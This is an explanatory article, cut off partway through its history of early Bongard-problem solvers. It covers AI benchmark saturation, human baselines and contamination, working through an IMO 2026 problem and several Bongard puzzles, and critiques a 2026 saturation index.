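# Benchmark saturation and the search for tests that humans pass and AI fails, with mathematical olympiads and Bongard problems as examples

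## What it means for humans to pass a test and AI to fail it

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Many benchmarks work like a school exam, with a list of questions, an answer key, and a score equal to the percentage of correct answers. Others give points for partial work or count the moves a system needs to finish a game. Researchers are particularly interested in benchmarks that people pass and AI systems fail, because such a gap points to an ability the systems still lack. Two very different tests have served that purpose. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, sets problems that almost no one can solve. The picture puzzles that the Soviet scientist Mikhail Bongard published in the 1960s were thought to need only ordinary eyesight and reasoning.

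### What a benchmark is for

A benchmark is always a sample, because nobody can test a system on every question it might meet. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks for language models, distinguishes between the ability a benchmark is meant to measure, the tasks chosen to represent that ability, and the score computed from the results. Things can go wrong at each step. In 12.3% of the benchmarks reviewed, all the tasks came from datasets that were easy to obtain, and such tasks may not represent the intended ability. Even a representative sample can mislead. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives two conditions for a high score to show a general ability. The model must not have trained on the test questions (training on them is called contamination), and it must have learned the intended concept rather than a shortcut that works on these questions but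 may fail elsewhere.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) write in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that people use benchmark scores to measure progress, decide which systems to deploy, and inform policy and regulation. A benchmark can rank two models for a company choosing between them until the benchmark saturates, meaning that the top systems all score so near its ceiling that nobody can reliably tell them apart. People can measure how far the field has come since last year by running old and new models on the same test. Safety teams often want to rule out a dangerous ability. If a model does badly on a good test of laboratory work with viruses, that is some reason to think it would be little help to a person trying to make a weapon. A hospital or law firm might reason the same way about a useful ability before giving a model a job.

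### One problem from the olympiad

The first IMO took place in Romania in 1959 with seven countries. Today more than 110 countries take part, according to the IMO, each with a team of up to six students who are under 20 and not yet at university. They sit two papers on consecutive days, with three problems and four and a half hours for each. Under the IMO's *Regulations* they may bring pens, rulers and compasses, but no books, calculators or computers. Each solution earns a whole number of points from 0 to 7, so a perfect score is 42. Partial progress can earn points, but full marks require a complete and correct proof.

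A student's team leaders and international coordinators provided by the host country independently assess each olympiad proof under a marking scheme that all the teams' leaders have approved, then meet to agree on a score. If they can't agree, the dispute goes to the captain for that problem, then to the chief coordinator and finally to a jury of all the team leaders. Few AI benchmarks take this much human work to score. The problems must also be new to competitions, and the organisers keep them secret until the exam, so no model trained before then can have seen that summer's six questions. Six is a very small sample, though, and one lucky or unlucky problem moves the score by a sixth.

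In Problem 1 of the 2026 contest, for example, Confucius has a blackboard with 2026 whole numbers on it, all greater than 1, with repeats allowed. In one move, he picks two numbers m and n, both greater than 1, and replaces them with their greatest common divisor, gcd(m, n), and the quotient lcm(m, n) / gcd(m, n), where lcm is the least common multiple. He repeats this until no move is possible. The contestant has to prove (a) that exactly one number M on the board is then greater than 1, and (b) that M does not depend on which moves he chooses.

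Suppose the board holds 4, 16 and 9. If Confucius picks 4 and 16, their gcd is 4 and their lcm is 16, so he writes 4 and 16/4 = 4. The two 4s then give 4 and 1. Finally, 4 and 9 give 1 and 36, and he has to stop, with M = 36. If he starts with 16 and 9 instead, he gets 1 and 144. Then 4 and 144 give 4 and 36, those give 4 and 9, and those give 1 and 36. This takes one more move, but M is still 36.

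The proof below follows Chen (2026), in *IMO 2026 Solution Notes*, with the small steps filled in. For part (a), gcd times lcm equals mn, so the two new numbers multiply to lcm(m, n), which is mn divided by the gcd. If the gcd is greater than 1, the product of all the numbers on the board falls. If the gcd is 1, the product stays the same, but the pair becomes 1 and mn, so the board gains a 1. The board never loses a 1, because no move can use one. The product is a positive whole number and can fall only finitely many times, and the board can hold at most 2026 ones, so the moves must end. They end when fewer than two numbers exceed 1. At least one always does, because the two new numbers multiply to lcm(m, n), which is greater than 1, so they can't both be 1.

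The idea needed for part (b) is to look at one prime at a time. For any prime p, we can list how many times p divides each number on the board. (For p = 2 and the board 4, 16, 9, the list is 2, 4, 0.) If p divides m exactly x times and n exactly y times, with x no larger than y, then p divides the gcd x times and the lcm y times, so the move replaces x and y with x and y − x. But gcd(x, y − x) = gcd(x, y), because any number that divides both x and y also divides their difference, and any number that divides x and y − x also divides their sum. So the gcd of the whole list never changes. At the end, every number except M is 1 and contributes a zero to the list, which doesn't affect the gcd. The number of times p divides M is therefore the gcd of the starting list. This holds for every prime, so the starting board determines M. On the board 4, 16, 9, the list for 2 is 2, 4, 0 and the list for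 3 is 0, 0, 2. Both have gcd 2, so M is 2² × 3² = 36.

None of this goes beyond school mathematics, and the organisers place one of the two most accessible problems first. The problem belongs in an olympiad because a student has to think of the exponents unprompted.

### One of Bongard's puzzles

A Bongard problem has twelve small black-and-white pictures. The six on the left all follow a rule that none of the six on the right follows, and the solver must state that rule. Foundalis explains in *Research on the Bongard Problems* that the right-hand pictures sometimes follow a rule of their own and sometimes just break the one on the left. Bongard put a hundred of these puzzles in the appendix of a book on pattern recognition.

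In Bongard problem 6, every picture on the left is a triangle and every picture on the right is a quadrilateral. According to the On-Line Encyclopedia of Bongard Problems' *BP6 Triangle vs. quadrilateral*, the shapes are either outlines or solid black, and a solver has to realise that this doesn't matter. It does matter in problem 3, where the rule is outline against solid. In problem 2 the rule is size, and in problem 8 it is whether the shape sits on the right or the left of its box. So the solver has to work out each time which features to look at and which to ignore. The features can be much stranger than corners. In problem 44, as Quanta Magazine's *Solution* explains, every drawing has a kink and two loops. On the left the kink falls between the loops, and on the right both loops lie on the same side of it.

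The answer to a Bongard problem is a sentence, and more than one sentence can be right, so each answer needs a judge. In *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026) accepted any rule that properly separates the two sides, even if Bongard had a different one in mind. They used two human raters and counted a rule as correct only if both agreed. In *Bongard in Wonderland*, Wüst, Woydt and colleagues (2024) had another AI model, GPT-4o, judge the AI answers, which is cheaper but adds another possible source of error.

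### Which humans?

A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. Papers often leave out much of this information. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 papers that introduced benchmarks for vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. Of these papers, 52 gave no human score, and about 28 others gave one without saying how many people had taken the test.

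When a test has a human baseline, "humans pass" can mean that a typical adult passes, that at least one member of a small panel passes, or that a trained expert passes. These claims are very different but easy to confuse.

To measure how typical adults perform, a researcher recruits people without regard to skill and reports their average score. Bongard problems were supposed to be easy for typical adults. Foundalis writes that nobody needs a degree to solve them, though he also calls some of Bongard's hundred rather hard. Wüst and colleagues came close to this method. They recruited 30 people online, requiring only that English be their first language, and gave them 99 of the puzzles over three sessions. But they invited back only people who had tried to answer more than half the puzzles in a session, which left 20. Those 20 were probably keener than typical adults, but they solved only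 about 47 puzzles on average.

The panel standard is weaker. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks that a nonprofit, the ARC Prize Foundation, builds to be easy for people and hard for AI. The third in the series consists of small games without instructions, and ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes it as 100% solvable by humans. This means that at least two members of the public, on a panel of around ten, beat each game. Across the 25 public games, only 145 of the 342 plays the foundation lists (42%) ended in a full solution. All ten people who tried one game beat it, but only two of fourteen beat another. Some players may have failed because they gave up, since *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a median of 5.9 minutes for failed attempts and 8.1 for successful ones. The 42% may therefore understate what people could do with more patience.

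The same gap appears in the first ARC-AGI. *H-ARC* (2024) gave each task to about ten people recruited online, and at least one of them solved it for 98.8% of the tasks. The average score was much lower, at 76% on the training tasks and 64% on the evaluation tasks, according to the LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*. Both are fair measures of human performance, but the first shows whether anyone in a small group can solve a task, and the second shows how well individuals do on average.

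*H-ARC* makes a fair case for the panel figure. If one of ten strangers can solve a task, the task is not broken and is in principle within human ability. But when a leaderboard puts that 100% next to a single AI system's score, it compares the system with the best of ten people on every task. Some hard tasks also pass the panel by luck. If only one person in ten can solve a task, the chance that at least two people in a random panel of ten solve it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 26%. A benchmark builder who tries enough hard tasks will therefore keep some that nine people in ten would fail.

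Olympiad problems meet only the expert standard. The contestants have come through national selection, and only a few of the more than 600 get a perfect score of 42 in a given year, sometimes one or none. When people call the IMO a test that humans pass, they mean that a handful of very well-trained teenagers pass it. ARC Prize (2025) calls the skills that tests of this sort measure "PhD++" skills and presents its own puzzles as the opposite choice.

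Even once the group of people is chosen, the test conditions can change their score. Kang and colleagues had 153 people answer questions about 960 images under controlled conditions. When an image flashed up for 80 milliseconds and the question came afterwards, people got 66.9% right. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they got 81.0%. Of the 20 AI models that took the same test, 13 beat 66.9% and only 6 beat 81.0%. An 80-millisecond glimpse is an extreme condition that no sensible exam would use. But even with unlimited viewing, showing people the question before the image as well as after it raised their score by 5.2 points. Hardly any of the papers in the audit give enough detail for a reader to reconstruct such conditions.

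A single paper can also combine very different human baselines. *VISTA* (2026), a paper about AI systems that play games and solve visual puzzles, takes its human scores from four earlier benchmarks. The humans were members of the public in one benchmark, 106 people recruited online in another, and 16 adults with university degrees in a third. In the fourth, they were two graduate students in computer science, and *VISTA* uses the novice's score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, recommends that developers state how many people took the test, their qualifications, how the developers found them and what resources they could use. The choice of group matters a great deal in that field because a model that matches a novice calls for different precautions from one that matches a virologist.

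### Which AI, and under what conditions?

"AI fails" describes only the models that were tested, at the time they were tested. Wüst and colleagues tried eight vision-language models on Bongard problems. If all eight failed a problem, that would be weak evidence about how a model released the following year would do.

Whether a model passes can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets and how many must succeed. A model with a 20% chance of solving a puzzle on each independent try will pass about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰) if one success in ten tries is enough. Wüst and colleagues gave each model three tries and, for most of their analysis, counted a puzzle as solved only if at least two succeeded. Under that criterion the same model passes about 10% of the time. The form of the question matters too. Besides asking models to state a puzzle's rule in their own words, they ran versions in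 which the model picked it from a list of 100 pairs of rules, or from a list of ten.

The comparison also depends on which tools are allowed. By default, ARC Prize gives models no web search and no means of running code, spends at most $10,000 on a run, and reports a single run without averaging. For ARC-AGI-3, it may test a model with two different harnesses, which are the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and may use. One harness is minimal, is the same for every company's models, and lets a model carry forward notes it has chosen to keep. The other uses the company's own methods for managing a long session. ARC Prize publishes the two results separately because they measure different things. The equivalent IMO rule bans calculators and computers, and it is not obvious how that should apply to a contestant that is itself a computer program.

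The right test conditions depend on what the score is for. To compare a model with people, it makes sense to give it the same resources the people had. Limiting it to those resources would be a mistake when the aim is to rule out a dangerous ability, because a model that fails when it can't run code may well pass when it can, and anyone who wants to misuse it can let it run code.

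## How benchmarks lose their value: from ImageNet and GLUE to the 2026 study of saturation

Humans clearly outscored AI on four of the best-known AI benchmarks when they were released. That lead lasted about five years on ImageNet, a photo-recognition contest, and about three on MMLU, a question-answering test. It lasted less than two years on each of GLUE and SuperGLUE, two tests of English.

### Four benchmarks that models overtook

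ImageNet is a collection of millions of labelled photographs. From 2010 its organisers ran a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, including many breeds of dog. A program could guess five categories for each photograph, and it made an error only if none matched the official label. The winner's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012 and 6.7% in 2014, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). In February 2015 Microsoft researchers reported 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, just below the human error rate of 5.1%. The winning rate fell to 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, and the organisers then retired the classification contest, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

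The figure of 5.1% came from one person, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 more at about one a minute. A second person practised on only 100 images and got 12.0% of the next 258 wrong, nearly half of them because they hadn't noticed that the right category was on the list. With 1,500 images, the first person's error rate has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about 0.6 points. The result from February 2015 was only 0.16 points lower, too small a difference to be evidence that the program was better than this person, but the 2.25% reached in 2017 was low enough.

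GLUE, from 2018, combines nine tasks that test understanding of English, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured a human baseline of 87.1 using online workers who had seen only brief instructions and 20 examples for each task. The best model's score rose from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 by May 2019 and 88.4 in early July.

By then GLUE had a successor, *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), which kept GLUE's two hardest tasks and added six that were difficult for existing methods. At its release, humans scored nearly 20 points higher than a strong model. On December 29, 2020, Microsoft's model DeBERTa scored 89.9 against a human baseline of 89.8, and a combination of several DeBERTa models had reached 90.3 by January 6, 2021, according to *DeBERTa* (2020).

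That lead depended on a single task. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) cautioned that a higher average did not mean a higher score on every task, and the combined model beat people on only three of the eight. One of those was a reading test called MultiRC, where the model led by 9.1 points. Without MultiRC, people would still have led by about 0.7 points. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) calculated that people also stay ahead, by 88.7 to 87.6, if the overall score is a geometric mean (the eighth root of the product of the eight scores). The human scores often came from group votes. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) explains that for tasks with no human score yet, the benchmark's creators took a majority vote of five workers on 100 questions, and admitted only workers who had done at least as well as the median in training.

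MMLU, a multiple-choice test published in 2020, covers 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% that year. In December 2023 Google reported 90.0% for Gemini Ultra, just above the 89.8% that MMLU's creators had estimated for human experts. Researchers built a harder version, MMLU-Pro. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) lists it among the tests that followed when earlier ones became too easy.

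### Better models, or models better at the test?

Benchmark scores may rise because systems have become better at the task. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by building a second ImageNet test. They collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website and roughly the same period as the originals, paid workers to label them under the original instructions, and ran a decade's worth of systems on both sets. The ranking hardly changed, and each extra point of accuracy on the old set came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. If researchers had merely tuned their systems to the old photographs, the newest systems should have lost much of their advantage on the new ones, because they came after the most tuning.

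All the systems did worse on the new photographs, though, by roughly 11 to 14 points. The best fell from 83% to 72%. Recht and colleagues think the new photographs were slightly harder, because the scores almost exactly matched the old ones when they kept only the easiest of the candidate images.

This experiment can't detect one kind of overfitting. The new labels came from the old labelling procedure, so a system that had learned the quirks of that procedure would have done well on both sets. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) collected labels by a more careful procedure for photographs that most papers already used as a test. Recent systems' gains were substantially smaller on these labels. Together, the two papers suggest that the systems had improved, but by less than their scores implied, because some of the gain came from learning how ImageNet's labellers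 tended to answer.

A model can learn patterns specific to a test without seeing its answers. GLUE's test data were private, yet models surpassed its human baseline in little more than a year. GLUE also had a separate set of diagnostic questions, written by experts to test particular features of language such as double negation. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, people averaged 0.80 on these questions. Wang and colleagues reported a score of 0.42 for models, at a time when the best model outscored people on GLUE itself. A system with a general grasp of English sentences should have done well on both.

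It can be hard to tell whether a model has learned a skill or has only been drilled for a test. In one GLUE task, the model has to work out what a pronoun refers to. For a long time, many teams submitted the most common answer to every question. Then several groups generated extra training examples, and the best score jumped to 90.4%, compared with about 96% for people. The extra examples may have taught the models about pronouns in general, or only about the kind of pronoun question used in GLUE.

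Contamination is more clear-cut, and it often happens by accident because developers train models on text from the web, where public benchmarks are posted. Akhtar and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples. They also cite an experiment in which researchers removed parts of real test questions and asked models to restore them, which GPT-4 and Claude did with suspiciously high accuracy. A model with no prior exposure to a question is unlikely to reproduce the exact wording of a missing answer option.

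Such checks can show that a model has seen a test, but not how many points it gained as a result. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) write that it is generally unknown whether saturation comes mainly from better models or from contamination. Recht and colleagues could learn more about ImageNet because they made a new test using the original method, a check that few benchmarks have had.

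### Wrong answer keys

A benchmark's ceiling can be well below 100% if some of its official answers are wrong. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the ImageNet photographs on which most papers report accuracy. About 12% of the original labels were incorrect. One photograph of a suspension bridge had the label "pier", and another labelled as a Saharan horned viper showed an American sidewinder. The team confirmed the snake's identity by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

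A system that gave one answer per photograph and always named something really there would score at most about 88% on ImageNet's original labels, because the other 12% of the labels are wrong. In practice it would score lower, because a third of the photographs show objects from several categories and the original labels accept only one. For example, a photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk and a sweatshirt. To score above 88%, a system has to reproduce some of the labellers' mistakes.

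Some systems appear to have learned to reproduce the mistakes in ImageNet's original labels. With the new labels, accuracy rose by at most 1.2% for systems trained on the original ones, but by 5–6% for general-purpose models that take both images and text. Part of the rise is due to more generous scoring, which now accepts any of several correct labels, but both kinds of system benefit from that. A likely reason for the difference is that the ImageNet-trained systems were already getting credit for repeating the original mistakes.

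The new labels are not perfect either. They come from seven trained annotators who are not experts on snakes or birds. In an earlier study of difficult images on which GPT-4o and the annotators disagreed, the annotators accepted the model's answer about half the time. They also saw AI models' predictions while they worked, which Volkov and colleagues acknowledge may have influenced their decisions. If so, the corrected labels will slightly overstate the accuracy of similar models.

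Other benchmarks have the same problem. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) notes that experts who rechecked MMLU found erroneous and ambiguous questions. In the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, automatic checks rejected working solutions to many of the tasks that models often failed. Keeping only the questions that models get wrong raises the share of errors, because a correct answer is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, which was built this way, have wrong labels.

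Errors in the answer key also distort comparisons between the best models. If the key to a 100-question test has six wrong answers, a model that answers every question correctly will score 94. A model that scores 96 must have given the same wrong answer as the key on at least two questions.

### How the 2026 study measures saturation

Akhtar and colleagues presented their study at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks that had clear scoring rules and reasonably current public scores and appeared in at least five reports, then added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps, which gave them 60 in total. A team of 23 researchers recorded the benchmarks' properties. The analysis covers 14 properties that relate to saturation,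 such as age, number of questions, and whether experts or crowdworkers wrote the material.

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when chance could explain the differences between the top models and the top scores are close to the ceiling. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark has stagnated. For example, the five best models might all score about 30% on a test, and a new kind of model may well spread the scores out again. In their conference slides, they give the first ARC-AGI as a benchmark where this happened.

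To put a number on saturation, they compare the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance alone might produce. Let s₁ and s₅ be the two models' scores, written as fractions, and let n be the number of questions. The calculation has four steps:

- Effective size: N = n^0.5, the square root of the number of questions
- Standard error of the gap: SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / N]
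- Relative gap: R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE
- Saturation index = exp(−R²)

If the two models have the same score, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap between their scores grows relative to its standard error, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

Suppose the best model scores 95% on a test of 400 questions and the fifth scores 93%. The effective size is √400 = 20, and the standard error is √[(0.0475 + 0.0651) / 20], or about 0.075. R is then 0.02 / 0.075, or about 0.27. This gives an index of about 0.93, so the benchmark counts as very highly saturated. If the scores were 80% and 50% instead, R would be about 2.1 and the index about 0.01.

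The square root in the first step greatly affects the index. The usual formula for a standard error would use all 400 questions (N = 400). With the same scores, the standard error in the first example would then shrink to about 0.017, R would rise to about 1.2, and the index would fall from 0.93 to 0.24, which counts as low saturation.

Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and they didn't want the largest to look unsaturated just because of their size. The table shows the five benchmarks they use as case studies. The last column repeats their calculation with the full number of questions.

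| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Index with √n | Index with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

LiveCodeBench, a programming test, goes from high saturation to the lowest category. Only 18.3% of the 60 benchmarks stay in the same category after this change, although their order from most to least saturated remains similar (rank correlation of 0.92). So the index is a reasonable guide to how benchmarks rank by saturation, but not to how many are saturated.

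ImageNet illustrates how cautious the square root is. (It isn't one of the 60 because it isn't a text benchmark.) In 2014 the winner's error rate was 6.66% and the runner-up's was 7.32%, on 100,000 test images. The organisers repeatedly drew random samples from those images and found that the difference was significant even at the 99.9% level. Taking the square root would reduce the 100,000 images to about 316. The standard error of the gap would then be about 2 points, three times the gap, so the contest would have had no clear winner.

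Some caution is reasonable, because scores can shift with the random seed or the test setup as well as the choice of questions, and public leaderboards often mix setups. But nobody measured that extra noise and found that it justified the square root. The formula also treats the two models as if they had answered different sets of questions. They answer the same ones, which usually makes the measured gap between them more reliable.

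The formula has no separate term for the ceiling, either. It uses the best score so far instead, so the best model is always at the ceiling by definition. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, although its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues interpret this as a sign of stagnation. The index therefore measures how tightly the top scores cluster, and a high value can mean either saturation or stagnation. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) instead separately rates how well a benchmark distinguishes between models, how much room for improvement is left and how widely developers use it.

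### Testing the study's findings

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those were at 0.9 or above. The common statement that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated comes from this count. Using the full number of questions can only lower the index, so 29 is at the high end of what this method could give.

The abstract also reports that saturation increases with age, from 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old to 54.5% of those more than five years old. The groups are so small that this difference could easily be due to chance, and Akhtar and colleagues say it isn't statistically significant. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of AI evaluation, calls it suggestive and warns against treating it as a law. Age did have one of the most consistent effects in a regression that included many properties, but a model with that many variables can fit 60 data points closely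 without generalizing well to other benchmarks.

However, the way the benchmarks were chosen may hide some of the effect of age. Most had to appear in at least five developer reports since 2022, and Deveci and Ataman found that developers tend to stop reporting a benchmark once their models do well on it. Old benchmarks that saturated before 2022 are therefore likely to be missing.

The number of questions was the other consistent predictor, with larger tests less saturated. Some of this pattern follows from the formula. If two benchmarks have the same top scores but one has 100 questions and the other 10,000, R is about three times as large for the second, so its index is lower. More questions do make small differences easier to detect, so the practical advice still holds, but the result doesn't show that models take longer to master large tests.

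Private test sets are the standard defence against contamination, so it is surprising that Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks and rejected the hypothesis that public ones saturate faster. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the rate among private benchmarks would run from about 7% to 93%. A sample this small could easily miss a large benefit, so it is still unknown whether privacy slows saturation. GLUE is better evidence for a narrower claim, that privacy alone doesn't prevent saturation. Privacy can stop a model from memorising the answers, but the model can still get better at the task, as it should.

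The study reports that expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones, and that several, including ARC-AGI, had resisted saturation for years. But the crowdsourced benchmarks were also older on average, so the effects of age and curation are hard to separate. Akhtar and colleagues write that the expert-curated benchmarks did better "at comparable ages", but they also list age as a remaining confounder. Experts may well write questions that last longer, but a fair test would compare expert and crowdsourced benchmarks released at the same time on the same subject, which this study wasn't designed to do.

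Age also explains some other apparent patterns. Multilingual benchmarks seemed to resist saturation because they were on average 16 months younger than the English-only ones. The 40 benchmarks with documented quality problems were more saturated than the other 20, but they were also almost 21 months older. Perhaps models exploit the flaws, or people have had more time to find them. Asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice made no meaningful difference to saturation.

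### Why a human-level score is a poor sign of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues reject the common practice of calling a benchmark saturated once a model matches the human baseline, mainly because the benchmark can still rank models that have all passed that baseline if their scores differ. Human baselines are also often missing or inconsistent. ImageNet continued to separate models that had passed the human score for at least two years. The winning error rate fell from 3.57% in 2015 to 2.25% in 2017, when all the leading systems were already below the 5.1% error rate of the one trained annotator.

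Saturation isn't always bad news. If the best models all reach the ceiling of a sound benchmark, they have probably mastered the ability it tests. Saturation becomes a problem when the models still differ in ways that matter and the scores no longer show it.

Deveci and Ataman use a much simpler rule, which counts a benchmark as saturated once any model scores at least 80%. They gathered the published results of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 52 benchmarks and found that models had reached 80% on 27 of them. Most of the saturated benchmarks tested mathematics, common sense, general knowledge or reading comprehension. Most programming benchmarks and most tests of skills specific to language models, such as using tools, remained below 80%.

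A fixed threshold is easy to apply, but it doesn't show whether a benchmark can still distinguish between models. By this rule, ImageNet would have been saturated in 2012, when the winner's error rate was 16.4%, yet it continued to separate systems for five more years. LiveBench, at 79%, would not count as saturated, even though its top five models have nearly equal scores.

Of the 25 benchmarks that Deveci and Ataman found still below 80%, 15 came out in 2025 and 8 in 2024. The other two, ActivityNet and EgoSchema, are older tests of video understanding. Deveci and Ataman conclude that models had passed nearly all the benchmarks released before 2025, but at most 37 of the 52 benchmarks can date from before 2025, and 10 of those, more than a quarter, were still below 80%. The conclusion would be true of benchmarks released before 2024, which is still a fast turnover.

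They also observe that models which do well on existing benchmarks often do much worse on a new one in the same field. They leave open whether contamination had inflated the old scores or the new questions are just harder.

### Getting more out of a saturated benchmark

New benchmarks take time and money to build, so some researchers have tried to learn more from the old ones. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* compares models' written solutions, on the assumption that two models may reach the same correct answer with different degrees of skill. For each half-year period, the team took questions that the three strongest models of the previous period had all answered correctly. An AI judge compared pairs of correct solutions, and the team used its verdicts to predict how newer models would do on harder questions.

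The predictions had 5.3 times less error than a baseline that used only the saturated scores. But that baseline gave every new model the average ability of the older ones, as if there had been no progress in six months, so one that allowed for the usual rate of improvement would have been harder to beat. In mathematics and science, the judge's predictions were no better than the original baseline in four of the ten periods tested. One of the clearest failures came in early 2025, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared and judges from late 2024 underestimated them.

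## 1967 to 2018: Bongard's puzzles as a goal for machine vision

Mikhail Bongard's hundred picture puzzles remained hard for machines far longer than ImageNet or GLUE did. In 2018, 51 years after he published them, the most successful program that worked directly from the pictures solved 35. This was partly because researchers had built only a handful of Bongard solvers in that time, but also because Bongard had designed the puzzles to defeat the usual methods.

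### Why Bongard drew a hundred puzzles

Bongard was a computer scientist who wanted to automate visual perception. His book was published in Moscow in 1967, under a title that means "The Problem of Recognition", and in English in 1970 as *Pattern Recognition*. *Phaeaco*, Foundalis's (2006) doctoral thesis about a program for solving the puzzles, explains that Bongard used only flat, motionless, black-and-white figures because his computers could handle only very simple images.

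Bongard used the puzzles in the appendix to argue against the pattern-recognition methods of the day. Those methods represented a picture as a list of numbers, such as one for each pixel, and treated the list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. To tell two classes of picture apart, a program looked for a hyperplane, a flat surface with one class on each side. Linhares (2000), in *A glimpse at the metaphysics of Bongard problems*, recounts Bongard's objection that two classes can be mixed like water in a sponge, so that no flat surface separates them. When the classes are triangles and quadrilaterals, for example, a small black triangle in one corner of a box shares no black pixels with a small black triangle in the opposite corner, but it shares many with a small black square in the same place as the first.

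Better measurements help only with some puzzles. In *Solving Bongard Problems with a Visual Language and Pragmatic Reasoning*, Depeweg, Rothkopf and Jäkel (2018) measured features such as the position, area and perimeter of each figure, then used a standard learning method to build a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the measurements. In problem 2, where the rule is large against small, the tree used perimeter, which is reasonable. In problem 71, every picture on the left has a figure inside a figure inside another figure, and no picture on the right does. The tree sorted all twelve pictures correctly, but it did so using small accidental differences in perimeter. If solving the problem only meant sorting the pictures, the tree would have solved it without finding the rule.

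A designer could add a measurement for nesting, but other puzzles need other features. Problem 18 separates shapes that have a narrow neck from shapes that don't. Problem 19 separates horizontal necks from vertical ones, and problem 20 depends on whether two dots lie on the same side of the neck. Few people would list necks as a basic visual feature before seeing these puzzles. Langenfeld and colleagues see the need to define new features for each puzzle as the essence of a Bongard problem.

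A long enough list would cover any hundred existing puzzles. Bongard's challenge was to build a solver that needs no special provision for each puzzle, and it is hard to tell from the score alone whether a designer has done so.

### When is a triangle three lines?

Bongard was unknown in the West until the American cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter came across the translation while writing *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). According to Foundalis, whose thesis Hofstadter supervised, Hofstadter was more impressed by the appendix than by the main text. He gave the puzzles a section titled "Bongard Problems", and the name is still used. He thought that skill at solving them lay close to the core of pure intelligence, if there is such a thing. He also drew 56 more and sketched a solver with many processes running in parallel, based on a speech-understanding system called HEARSAY II. Linhares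 writes that Hofstadter gave up the idea of building it because the task was too large for the technology of the time.

Linhares himself asked what a solver should take as its input, and argued that the natural two-part design can't work for Bongard problems in general. In that design, a vision module turns each picture into a description, such as "one small outlined triangle", and a reasoning module then compares the twelve descriptions. In problem 6, a triangle counts as one figure. In problem 85, the pictures on the left each consist of three lines, and in one of them the lines happen to meet and form a triangle. A vision module that examines one picture at a time can't determine whether to describe a triangle or three lines. If it examines the other pictures to find out, it is already doing the comparison meant for the reasoning module.

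Linhares argues that the vision module could not solve this by passing on both descriptions and leaving the choice until later, because two descriptions would not be enough. A triangle can also be seen as two pieces that happen to touch. Crossing lines count as whole in problem 85, but in problem 87 each crossing cuts them into separate pieces. Once a designer has fixed a set of categories, somebody can always draw a puzzle that falls outside it.

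This argument is strong against any fixed list of descriptions, but weaker against a program that builds descriptions by combining a few basic parts, because such a program can produce far more descriptions than its designer wrote down. How much a modest set of parts can describe is a practical question, and the solvers give some evidence.

### Two early solvers and the help they had

V. V. Maksimov, a student of Bongard's, built a solver in the early 1970s on a computer with about 64 kilobytes of memory. Each picture was 45 by 64 pixels. The program applied simple operations to a picture, such as tracing a figure's outline, filling it in, or finding its convex hull (the shape an elastic band would make around it). It then applied the same operations to the results and took measurements such as area. It stopped when it found a chain of operations that gave the same yes-or-no answer for every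 picture on the left and the opposite answer for every picture on the right.

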